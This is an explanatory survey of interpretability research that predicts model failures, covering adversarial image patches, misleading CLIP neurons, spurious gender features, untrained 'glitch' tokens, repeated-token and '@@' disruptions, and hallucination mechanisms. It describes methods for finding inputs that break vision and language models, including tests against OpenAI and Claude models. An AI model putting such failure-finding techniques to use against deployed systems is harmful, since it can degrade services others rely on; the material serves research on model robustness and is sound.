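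The program found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet examples the team knew of, including those of Carter and colleagues. The team then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each of the 1,000 classes with the five the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 3,451 (6.9 per cent) caused the intended error at least half the time. The best patch for a pair met this threshold in 963 of the 5,000 pairs.

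For comparison, the researchers cut patches from photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4 per cent reached the same standard. The unrelated objects the program found, such as cats that make the network mistake photocopiers for printers, therefore worked about two thirds as often as actual pieces of the target. The best ten of 300 random images would also include some that worked by luck, but the paper gives no figure for this lower reference point. The success rates are also probably too high, because the program selected its patches using all 50 validation photographs of each class, and the rates come from 50 photographs per class as well.

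Results were much worse for unrelated classes. The team tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic object, because a vision system that misses pedestrians is dangerous. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time, but the generated patches usually did.

Some of the failures seem to come from the data. For instance, the network mistakes a tandem bicycle for a tricycle when young children are in the image. Others are harder to explain that way, such as the network's output of "killer whale" in response to black and white birds.

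### Finding misleading words in CLIP's neurons

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) returned to individual neurons and used a stronger control. OpenAI's CLIP model converts images and captions into lists of numbers in a shared space. To classify an image, it compares the image with captions such as "A photo of a horse" and picks the closest.

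A neuron in CLIP has almost no direct effect on the output, and ablating it shows little because other neurons make up for its loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated the effect that passes from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output:

effect = sum over heads and image regions of (activation × attention) × (fixed direction)

The first bracket depends on the image, while the second depends only on the weights. One direction per neuron captured the total effect with almost no loss of accuracy, although the directions could in principle differ between heads. Captions share the same space, so the researchers could write each direction as a combination of words. The words for one neuron included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet".

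To make CLIP mistake a horse for a car, for example, the method selects the 100 neurons that best separate the two classes and collects the 25 words that contribute most towards "automobile". A language model writes scenes that combine these words with a horse and leave out anything to do with cars, and an image generator draws the scenes. CLIP then classifies each image as a horse or an automobile. The researchers made 100 images at a time, repeated this three times, and removed by hand any image that showed a car or lacked a horse.

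They repeated the process with words from 100 random neurons, with words from neurons described by the effect of ablating them, and with words that CLIP places closest to the difference between the two classes. The table gives the number of images per 100 that fooled CLIP.

| Shown → answered | Chosen neurons | Random neurons | Neurons described by ablation | Closest words, no neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
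| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Average | 9.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Inserting words from random neurons is close to a random-insertion control, because only the source of the words differs. Extra objects in the scene cannot explain a rise from 0.6 to 9.7. The closest words are a tougher comparison, because finding them requires no analysis of neurons. For birds and frogs, the difference between 8.0 and 5.0 is smaller than the variation between runs, but the words from the neurons did clearly better on the other four pairs.

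Still, about nine in ten of the images did not fool CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that the generator can leave out a crucial object and that one neuron's activity may keep another from becoming active. The second problem also made the error rate in GPT-2 hard to predict from a single component. The five pairs were also hand-picked from the 90 that the ten classes allow.

### Gender and profession in biographies

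The same reasoning works for text. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label every biography in it correctly using gender alone.

The team used sparse autoencoders to find 67 features that affected the classifier's answers. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probability changed when they ablated it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote words associated with women. If the classifier relies on these features, it should mistake male nurses for professors and female professors for nurses. Male professors and female nurses are the controls.

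The test set had equal numbers of all four groups. The classifier named the right profession for 61.9 per cent of the biographies, and its answers matched the pattern "man means professor, woman means nurse" for 87.4 per cent. The pattern is right for the control half and wrong for the targeted half. If *a* is the accuracy on the control half and *b* the accuracy on the targeted half, then (*a* + *b*)/2 = 61.9 and (*a* + 100 − *b*)/2 = 87.4, which gives *a* = 99.3 and *b* = 24.5. The same calculation gives the middle columns below for the other classifiers.

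| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses | Lowest of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The original classifier did much worse than guessing on the targeted groups, and removing the features fixed most of the errors. This is better causal evidence than the pasted objects provide, because the researchers changed the suspected cause inside the model as well as the input. Removing 55 individual neurons instead of the features raised overall accuracy only to 75.5 per cent, even with the balanced test data.

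The result is less impressive as a discovery, because Marks and colleagues created the bias themselves by choosing the training data, and anyone who read that data would have predicted the errors. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post about their technique, SHIFT, makes a related point. Removing ten features from the model's input stage, where features mostly reflect individual words, gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies and training a new classifier at an earlier layer gave 93.7 per cent, without a sparse autoencoder. The post concludes that this task is too easy to show the technique's value, not that the technique is bad. A fairer test would involve a cue that is not visible in single words.

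### Newer models

Since 2025, researchers have applied these tools to larger language models and to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M. This reduced stereotypes that link professions to race and gender, but the model could still recognise the groups associated with names. Choosing features by their effect on the output worked best for biases about professions, while choosing them by correlation worked better for biases about education.

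Work on vision-language models has mostly focused on flagging or explaining errors. *FailSAE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to predict when such a model will fail, and reports accurate predictions. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies false warnings that a machine may strike a worker on a construction site. It trains sparse autoencoders at five points in the model to see whether single features represent the worker, the excavator and the spatial relation between them. Its diagnosis, as given in the title, is that seeing the two together outweighs the evidence of where they are. This implies a class of test images in which a worker and an excavator are both present but safely apart.

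Other researchers look for similar errors without examining the model's internals. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a benchmark of misleading correlations for large vision-language models. A large drop in accuracy when a misleading cue is present counts as evidence that the model relies on that cue. *SPELUNKA*, a 2026 framework, is meant to find and label such correlations without a predefined classification task.

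### Searching without an explanation

A search can also find failures without any account of what neurons do. In black-box optimisation, a program repeatedly changes an input and keeps the changes that make the wrong answer more likely, using only the model's outputs. A search with access to the model's internals can be faster, and it still doesn't require anyone to interpret them. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that optimised patches are far more effective than their baseballs. In the clothing experiment, too, optimised patches usually worked, while natural objects almost never did. Optimisation is therefore probably the better method for someone who only wants to show that a model can fail.

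The usual reply is that a described cause covers a class of images, while an optimised patch is one instance. Unlike a patch of coloured noise that makes a model classify bees as flies, the description "bees with coloured balls" helps predict which ordinary photographs the model will misclassify. It also suggests what to leave out of a control and what kind of pictures to add to the training data.

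This is a good argument for describing the causes of failures, but they can be described without looking inside the model. McCoy and colleagues described a large class of failures from the training data, and Casper and colleagues found the coloured balls by looking at optimised pictures. The case for using internals is strongest for failures that look arbitrary from outside, such as the baseball and the shark. The CLIP experiment is the best evidence for it, because words from the chosen neurons did better on average than words chosen without neurons. However, the experiment did not compare the method with optimisation on an equal budget.

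Using a model's internals can also reduce the computation a search needs. Testing all 265,457 natural images on 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes. The automated method processed the natural images once for all pairs. For each pair, it then needed 15,000 runs to test its 300 candidates and roughly 20,000 runs, each more demanding, to make the ten generated patches. A sensible black-box search would also discard most candidates early, so the real saving is smaller than the difference between these counts.

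An evaluator can also estimate how often a described class occurs. Few people photograph baseballs next to whales, but many families own a tandem, so someone could collect ordinary photographs of children beside tandems and count how often the network labels them "tricycle". The copy-paste experiments measured errors only on edited images, and a pasted child may affect the network differently from one who was there when the picture was taken.

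## Failures predicted from the weights and circuits of language models

Researchers can predict one failure of language models from the weights alone. Some entries in a model's vocabulary hardly ever occurred in its training data, and the model often cannot repeat them when asked. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, predicted which entries these would be in 24 models and then tested the predictions. Their work is the clearest example of a failure that was predicted from a model's internals and then confirmed.

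### Tokens that training left out

A language model reads and writes tokens, the words and word fragments in a fixed vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer builds this vocabulary before training starts. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes as tokens and repeatedly adds a new token by joining two that often appear side by side in a sample of text. This sample is smaller than the model's training text and sometimes quite different from it. A string that is common in the sample but missing from the training text becomes a token that the model learns almost nothing about. The most famous example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username.

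The method also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for the username " TheNitromeFan" and another for " TheNitrome", which it created while building the longer one. Text that contains the full name produces the longer token, so the fragment rarely appears in the model's input. A single document can be enough to create such tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one file of solutions for a Wordle game in the tokenizer's public training data.

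The weights show which tokens never occurred in the training text. Every token has an input vector, which represents it when the model reads it, and an output vector, which determines its score as the next token. Some models use the same vector for both. In other models, the training text affects a token's input vector only if the token occurs in it. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, so the input vector of an unused token shrinks towards zero. Without weight decay, it stays at its starting value, which is usually small.

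Output vectors behave differently, because each training step raises the probability of the correct next token and lowers the probability of all the others. In the simplest form of training, one step changes the output vector of an incorrect token by

change = −(learning rate) × *p* × *h*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token and *h* is the list of activations after the last layer. An unused token is never the correct one, so every step pushes its vector away from *h*. All unused tokens receive roughly the same pushes and end up pointing in roughly the same direction.

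To find that direction, Land and Bartolo took tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later use, and averaged their output vectors. If *u* is this average and *e* is the output vector of some other token, the indicator is the cosine distance between them:

distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|)

It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For models with separate input vectors, the researchers used the length of the input vector instead, which requires no reference tokens.

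The researchers predicted that the model would fail to produce the tokens with the lowest values even when the context makes them almost certain. They excluded tokens that cannot be tested this way, such as pieces of a single character, and tested the 2 per cent of tokens with the lowest values. They wrote three prompts in which any ordinary token would be the obvious continuation. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives a long series of identical trials. Another shows an assistant that always explains a phrase in the same words, and the third repeats the token. They counted a failure as confirmed if the token's probability stayed below 1 per cent on all three prompts.

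| Model | Tokens tested | Failures confirmed | Share of tested tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 3.1% | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 6.7% | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 15.6% | 0.31% |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 20.0% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 21.9% | 0.43% |
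| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 61.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 82.6% | 1.6% |

These shares are hard to interpret without the failure rate among other tokens. For OLMo, a model with public training data, Land and Bartolo ran the test on all 49,575 suitable tokens. Only 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 tokens with the lowest values, which were the ones predicted to fail. The failure rate was 17.6 per cent among the predicted tokens and about 0.03 per cent among the rest. A random selection of 993 tokens would have contained about four failures on average.

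Counting tokens in OLMo's training data also tested the cause directly. The indicators closely followed the counts, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Comparisons between models support the same explanation. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use almost the same tokenizer, which was built from GPT-NeoX's training data. GPT-NeoX had ten confirmed failures, while OLMo had more than 170. Similarly, GPT-J reused GPT-2's vocabulary with different training data and had three times as many failures as GPT-2 XL.

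The test wrongly flags some tokens and misses some faulty ones. Jamba almost never outputs the special token that marks the start of a text, even though the token was clearly part of its training, because the token occurs only in inputs. Other tokens pass the strict threshold of 1 per cent but still cause mistakes in normal use. The 2 per cent cut-off is also too low for some models. When more than four fifths of the tested tokens fail, as in Qwen1.5, many of the untested ones would probably fail too.

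### How much the weights contribute

An ordinary benchmark would almost certainly miss these failures, because its questions consist of ordinary text, where these tokens rarely occur. Behavioural evaluation could still find them by testing every token in the vocabulary, as the full test of OLMo did. That took only about 50 times as many tests as checking just the predicted tokens, so the ranking reduces the number of tests but is not essential to the search.

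The idea of testing models on single tokens was not obvious, and it came partly from looking at the weights. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who described " SolidGoldMagikarp" in 2023, reported that such tokens clustered near the centre of the space of input vectors. Someone with the tokenizer and the full training data could find the same tokens by counting how often each one appears, but few developers publish their data.

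Land and Bartolo also applied their findings to models whose weights are not public. Older OpenAI models share a tokenizer with several open models, so tokens that were untrained in the open models were good candidates for testing. They put these strings into a list of made-up passwords and asked each model to reformat the list without changing the passwords. Every OpenAI model they tested that was older than GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong. For Claude 2.1, they used the tokenizer Anthropic had provided for Claude 2 and looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones. Some of these tokens caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which use a different tokenizer.

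Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, try to find such tokens more efficiently by searching for ones that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy of its answer, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Starting from one token, the program estimates the entropy for the 32 tokens with the most similar input vectors, measures it for the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy.

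They compared this search with Land and Bartolo's ranking and with GlitchHunter, an older method that looks for clusters of similar vectors. The table gives the average number of faulty tokens each method found across ten models.

| Method | Among the first 1,000 tokens | Among the first 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | 40.9 | 93.0 |
| Land and Bartolo's ranking | 553.9 | 885.6 |
| GlitchMiner | 612.0 | 980.1 |

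The results behind this average differ widely between models. On Llama 2, GlitchMiner found 319 faulty tokens in the first 1,000 and the ranking found 100, while on Llama 3.1 GlitchMiner found 568 and the ranking found 664. Wu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and they counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it on three prompts. This is a looser standard than a probability below 1 per cent, so their counts are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

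GlitchMiner's lead of about 10 per cent suggests that a search can work without explaining why the tokens fail. However, the search has to query the model throughout, whereas ranking the tokens from the weights takes one calculation.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) predicts which tokens are faulty from the output vectors alone, without testing the model's behaviour. The method splits the matrix of output vectors into directions, ordered by strength, and scores each token by how much it contributes to the strong ones. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, 9,819 of the 201,088 tokens scored below the cut-off of 4.07, which made them suspects. They included strings from Chinese gambling spam and one token that users had already reported as faulty. That token scored 0.87, far below the cut-off, so its place on the list is unlikely to be luck. But one known case is little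 evidence of how many of the other 9,818 cause errors, and many of them are blank entries held in reserve.

Miyashita also mentions a practitioner's estimate that one person could read through a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens in about half a day. For this failure mode, the alternatives to an internal method are therefore about half a day of reading or a few hours of computing.

### A repeated word that resembles the start of a text

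Untrained tokens are a fault in individual rows of the weights, but other failures arise from how components work together and are harder to list. By 2023, researchers knew that a chatbot asked to repeat one word indefinitely could drift into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this to how a model recognises the first token of a text.

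An attention head's shares of attention always add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to move must still attend to something. It tends to place most of its attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The model's early layers must therefore mark the first token. In models that write text, heads can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so at the first position a head in the first layer can copy information only from that token itself. Later neurons respond to the result and give the position unusually large activations, which then attract the attention of later heads.

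Now suppose that the following tokens are all the same word. A head's output is a weighted average of the vectors it copies,

output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

where the weights *a* add up to one. In models such as Llama 2, a token's position affects where a head attends but not the vector it copies. In the first layer, all the vectors *v* are therefore identical, and their average is the same vector whatever the weights are. The tenth copy of the word gets the same output as the first, and the neurons that mark the start of a text respond to it too. Most inputs begin with a special marker, so the match is only approximate, but it becomes closer as the run of words grows and the marker receives a smaller share of the attention.

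This account implies that a sequence of different tokens should cause the same problem if the first attention layer treats them alike, because the neurons respond to that layer's output. Yona and colleagues found such sequences and showed that they disrupt the circuit in a similar way. They also stopped the failure with a small change to the model that did not harm its general performance.

The repeated words are weak evidence for the account, because the researchers started from that failure and looked for its cause. The sequences without repetition are better evidence, because nobody would expect them to cause trouble from the original observation alone. They are also the failures that behavioural evaluation would be least likely to find. An ordinary benchmark would contain neither kind of input, but some curious users did ask models to repeat a word a thousand times. Sequences of different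 tokens that the first layer processes similarly appear arbitrary from outside, so users would be unlikely to try them.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

A component may also do two jobs that require different behaviour, and a cue from one job can then disturb the other. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to cause errors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

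They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. A person can see how much room is left, but the model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths in characters. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

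In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and its full stop, so the model should start a new line. It gave the line break a probability of 0.79.

The model stores the character count as a position along a twisted curve. Along a single direction, 150 counts would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbours. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between the average activations for different counts. Ten sparse features cover the curve in overlapping ranges. At the last word of the example, two of these features are active, one that covers about 35 to 55 characters and another that covers about 45 to 65.

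Several attention heads compare this count with the line width, which the model stores at the line breaks. Their weights rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, so that a count matches a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One such head would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but others have different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the remaining space. Later features compare this estimate with the length of the next word.

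Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the model's internal character count. They replaced the activations for a count of 42 with the average activations for other counts, and the probability of a line break changed accordingly. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

To find inputs that would mislead the model, the researchers looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to the string "@@" in git diffs, which list changes to computer code. There, the model may need to start counting from "@@" instead of from the line break. The researchers expected that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning, would draw the heads' attention away from the line break and disturb the count.

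They inserted it into the aluminium example without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to it as predicted, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. For comparison, they inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break moderately and left it as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, mostly ones that looked like code or separators, such as ">>" and "}}". The sequences that diverted the heads' attention most also tended to lower the probability most.

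The team predicted only the effect of "@@" from the heads' behaviour. The other sequences served mainly as controls, and the team noticed the pattern among them afterwards. They were good controls because they added the same number of characters at the same positions. Without them, the result would show only that strange characters disrupt the model. But nearly all of this evidence comes from one short passage about aluminium.

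A different task makes the explanation more convincing. The team asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter and inserted "@@" into one of them. This changed the answer regardless of the order of the options. But when the text after the "@@" was longer than the other option, the model picked the other option as the shorter one. This fits the explanation that the count restarts at the "@@", which is more specific than saying that the "@@" generally confuses the model.

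People rarely put fragments of git diffs into ordinary paragraphs, so a line-breaking benchmark would probably not include this case, and the failure has little practical importance. It is useful mainly because it shows that a component's other uses can suggest where it will fail.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary errors on the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They wrapped 300 documents at widths of up to 300 characters and measured how far the model's first line break was from the right place. The average error was 13.5 characters, and errors were larger when the lines were wide. When the model had only one to three earlier lines to learn from, the average error was 32.9 characters.

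This model also represents its character counts along a curve, roughly a helix. Todd and colleagues trained it to move its activations closer to an ideal helix, without using the correct line breaks. The average error fell to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

These results suggest that the curve matters for the task, but they don't show that a distorted curve caused the original errors. When the team copied the improved curve into the untrained model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so training had also changed something else that mattered. The researchers suggest that a model represents rare values less accurately, which would explain why it makes more errors on wide lines. They say this is consistent with their results, but they did not use it to predict the errors beforehand. A simple behavioural test with a range of widths finds these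 errors without using the helix.

### Familiar names and invented facts

Language models sometimes invent facts about people, films or places, a failure with far more practical importance than the previous one. At other times they say that they don't know. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at one response or the other.

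Researchers found features in a language model that promote declining to answer and are active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. Other features activate when the question contains a familiar name, and these suppress the refusal. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the refusal and the model answers "basketball". If the user asks about an invented person called Michael Batkin, the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model claimed to know which sport Batkin played.

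A model can recognise a person's name without being able to recall a particular fact about them. If recognition alone turns off the model's refusal to answer, the model should invent answers in such cases. It should be more likely to decline the same question about someone whose name it does not recognise.

In an example consistent with this, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a member of their team, it said it could not name one with confidence. The team chose this single pair of questions to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

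Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders to compare names the models could answer questions about with names they could not, across athletes, films, songs and cities. Some features were active for familiar names of all four kinds, and others for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the "familiar" features made the models more likely to invent facts about unknown names, and strengthening the "unfamiliar" ones made them refuse questions they normally answered.

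Two teams found a similar switch in models from different companies, which makes the account more credible. But both sets of experiments mostly changed activations inside the model, which shows what the features can do but not how often real questions produce the same combination. A direct test would use facts that the model cannot recall and vary only how famous the person is. If the account is correct, the model will invent answers more often for the famous people. Finding no difference or the opposite result would be a serious problem for the account.

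Benchmarks of factual questions already show that models invent facts, but they are less suited to showing this particular pattern. If a benchmark compares famous people with obscure ones in general, the model will probably do better on the famous ones because it has learned more about them. The predicted weakness becomes visible only when the facts are equally obscure. The mechanism helps researchers choose which questions to compare, though someone could also choose them on a hunch about overconfidence.

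### Acronyms and the letter Q

Researchers who know a circuit cannot always tell which inputs will break it. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studied a simple task in GPT-2 small. Given a phrase such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model has to supply the last letter of the acronym, "O".

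To find the heads responsible, they first patched in activations from a phrase with a different third word, one head at a time, and measured how far the correct letter's lead over the other capitals fell. Three heads accounted for most of the effect. These heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter, much as the name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit copy names.

This description gives no reason to expect some letters to be harder than others. To find failures, the team used an adversarial search that starts with a phrase the model completes correctly and adjusts the input vector of the third word to make the right letter less likely. At each step, the search moves to the nearest vector that belongs to a real noun, so the result is always a readable phrase. The team collected 1,000 phrases on which the model gave the wrong letter.

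For each letter, they compared its share of these failures with its share of the original phrases:

relative increase = (share among failures − original share) / original share

The letters A and S stood out, with values of about 6 and 3. The team then calculated how much each head in the circuit contributed to each letter's score. On the phrases with A, all three heads pushed the model away from the right answer. The eleventh head in the eleventh layer did so far more than the others, and it raised the score of the letter Q. The phrases with S gave the same result.

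The search found the failure mode, and the circuit helped to locate its source. A developer who wants to repair the model can therefore examine one head instead of 144. But the circuit explained a failure that was already known. García-Carrasco and colleagues did not explain why the head confuses A and S with Q, and they did not remove the head to see whether the correct letters returned. They left repairs to future work.

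The search may have been unnecessary. Only the third word changed, and it came from a limited list of nouns, so the team could have run the model on all of them and counted the errors for each letter. A and S would probably have stood out this way too. The team argues that trying all alternatives quickly becomes impossible as phrases grow longer, but that concern applies to phrases in which every word can change.

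The finding could still lead to real predictions. If the head's preference for Q causes the errors, weakening its effect on Q's score should correct many of them without changing the model's answers for phrases with other letters. The head might also help to predict the first or second letter of an acronym. If it does, A and S should cause errors there too. The team did not study those positions, so such errors would be new evidence.

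## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones

The hundred copies of BERT gave almost the same answers on ordinary sentence pairs and very different ones on HANS. Anyone choosing between such copies would want to know how each will handle unfamiliar sentences before a test like HANS exists. Li and colleagues tried to predict such differences using only the way each model processes familiar inputs, and worked with models small enough to train by the hundred. Huang and colleagues studied one much larger model and tried to predict which of its answers were wrong. The two groups disagree about whether an internal sign must cause the behaviour it predicts.

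### Brackets that fit two rules

Li and colleagues' 270 small transformers could fit their training data with either a counting rule or a nesting rule. Under the counting rule, a string must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from left to right. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule because it has two of each, but it breaks the nesting rule because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

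If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols, and *n* is the length of the string, the rules are

counting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j* from 1 to *n*

Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules, like "(())", and half satisfied neither, like "()))". For the final test, the researchers generated 1,000 strings that satisfied only one of the rules. The training data contained no strings of this kind.

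The team trained models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. Every model was at least 99 per cent accurate on new strings like those in training.

Sixty-six models accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of the strings, and only three rejected them all. No model with a single layer learned the nesting rule. Most models with two layers leaned towards nesting, while some with three layers leaned towards nesting and others towards counting.

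On unfamiliar strings, eighteen models followed a rule that the researchers had not planned for, accepting every string that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. These models cannot have been using this rule on familiar strings, where it would accept every valid string and about half of the invalid ones, for an accuracy of about 75 per cent. All eighteen had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, because models that ended up counting often seemed to go through a phase of judging by the first symbol. On this account, the models learned to suppress the old rule on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

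The team found this third rule with a behavioural test, by grouping the models according to their outputs on the test strings. An evaluator who looked only for signs of counting or nesting inside the models would probably have missed it.

### A head that tracks violations

To predict which models would nest, Li and colleagues examined attention on familiar strings. A position is a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones, as at the third and fourth positions in "()))". The model outputs its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the team measured how strongly each head attended from that marker to each bracket.

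A head tracks violations on a string if some attention threshold separates the violations from the other positions, with the violations either all above it or all below it. For example, a head that gives the four brackets of "()))" attention of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 tracks violations, because the last two brackets are the violations and only they are above 0.3. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

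A properly nested string has no violations, so both rules reject all the relevant familiar strings. A model can reject them by counting alone, without locating any violations. If it tracks violations anyway, that is a reasonable sign that it has learned something about nesting.

Li and colleagues found no hierarchical heads in the first layer of any model. This makes sense because a first-layer head receives information about individual brackets, but a violation depends on all the brackets before it. This may help explain why one-layer models never learned to nest.

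Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings, but only 68 per cent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. A hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a model will reject most badly nested strings, while the absence of one is weaker evidence that the model will fail by accepting them.

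A precision of 96 per cent would also be unimpressive if nearly all the models nested. The AUC-ROC is a better measure here. It is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the hierarchical head with two other predictors across all 270 models.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
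|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics on familiar strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For randomly chosen models, depth, number of heads and weight decay predicted behaviour better than internal signs did, partly because a model with one layer never nests. When the team held out all the models with one combination of depth and weight decay, the training settings were hardly better than guessing, while the internal signs kept much of their predictive value. Internal evidence is therefore most useful for a model unlike those already tested.

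The attention statistics are generic summaries, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They have nothing to do with violations, yet they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical head did, so prediction did not require understanding the internals. But using the statistics required a classifier trained on models whose behaviour on the test strings was already known. A researcher who knows what the hierarchical pattern means can tell which way the prediction should go without having tested any model on such strings.

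### Turning statements into questions

The bracket task is artificial, so Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. The models share the same design, with six layers and about 19 million parameters each. They differ essentially only in their random seeds, so one cannot predict from the training settings how their behaviour will differ.

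A model has to move "does" to the front to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question. It can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and both rules give the same result for every training sentence. The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

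The sign in this case was an attention head in one of the first three layers that, on at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences, placed more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76 per cent of those 59 favoured the main auxiliary on the unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that favoured it, 85 per cent had such a head.

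By these percentages, about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the grammatical rule, compared with about eight of the 20 without it. About two thirds of all the models followed that rule, so knowing whether a model had the head improved predictions only moderately. The head's AUC-ROC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for general attention statistics. The result is more useful than these figures make it look, because the models did equally well on familiar sentences and shared their training settings, which would have left an evaluator with little other evidence for a prediction.

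### When removing the sign improves the behaviour

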